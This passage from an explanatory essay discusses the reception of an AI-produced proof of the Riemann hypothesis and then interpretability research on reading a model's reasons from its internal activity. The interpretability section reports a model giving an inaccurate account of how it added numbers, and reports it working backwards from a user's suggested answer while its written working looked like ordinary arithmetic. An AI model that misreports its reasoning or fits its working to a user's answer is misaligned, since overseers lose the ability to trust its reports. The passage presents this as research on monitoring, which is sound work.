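The Riemann proof became more manageable within days. A group at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut it to about 300,000 lines, roughly 1/58 of its original length. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page explanation that several AI models wrote under his direction, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. The company Axiom extended the method to a more general form of the hypothesis, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

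These results are impressive, but people used AI at every stage, so they are evidence of what people can do with AI's help. Axiom's extension shows that the method works beyond the original problem, but it doesn't show that anyone could now use the method alone. Researchers could test this by giving number theorists a related problem to solve without AI, and comparing those who had studied one of the new explanations with those who hadn't. None of these projects included such a test, and two weeks would be too soon for one anyway.

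It is also unclear how much people can learn from the proof. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields that the proof draws on and reports that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Zador, who isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching further ahead than any person could. If that is right, the proof may be a very long combination of familiar tools, with no central idea to learn. The shortening counts somewhat against this, because it shows that most of the original length was unnecessary. Alpöge thinks the difficulty is a sign that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. On his view, they could use the proof to find those concepts, and what they would learn is a definition that nobody has written yet.

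Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' Move 37. The comparison works in one respect, because experts could confirm that both were right before they could say why. Go players eventually absorbed AlphaGo's idea. In recollections collected by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver says that people now regard such moves as reasonable. But Go players had to wait about a year and a half for Leela Zero, whereas mathematicians could question capable models on the day the proof appeared.

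Students may find it harder to benefit. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that experts expect graduate students to be affected most. Students learn to do research largely by struggling with unsolved problems. If an AI can solve a suitable problem in an afternoon, a student who consults it too early loses that practice, much as the chess students did when they pressed the button.

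### Reading a model's reasons from its internal activity

If a model's own account can't be trusted to be complete, researchers can look for its reasons in the numbers its network computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed that its last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That explanation could teach a child to add, but it apparently didn't describe what the model had done.

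In another example, the model had to work out a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested a final answer. The written working looked like ordinary arithmetic, but the internal features showed that the model had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to an intermediate number that would produce it. Planted-cue tests detect the same kind of omission, but here the researchers could see how the cue had affected the working.

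Tracing a single answer this way takes a lot of expert effort. It is quicker to have a language model translate the model's internal activity into text. In December 2025, Karvonen and others described "activation oracles", models trained to take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in plain English. The oracles could recover information that researchers had trained into a model but that didn't appear in the text that model was reading.

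Like any other explanation, a translation can be plausible but wrong, so it needs checking. Researchers can hide a known fact in a model and see whether the translator finds it. They can also change the activity that supposedly represents a reason and see whether the model's answer changes. If it doesn't, that reason probably didn't produce the answer.

Such translations may help people monitor models sooner than they help people learn from them, because monitoring is much easier than teaching. A translation can be useful for monitoring if it shows that a model is working backwards from a user's answer, even if it doesn't explain the mathematics. To learn from the model, a mathematician would need the translation to identify the idea that makes a proof work, and there may be no word for that idea yet. When researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, they had no names for them and taught them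 to the grandmasters through positions and moves.
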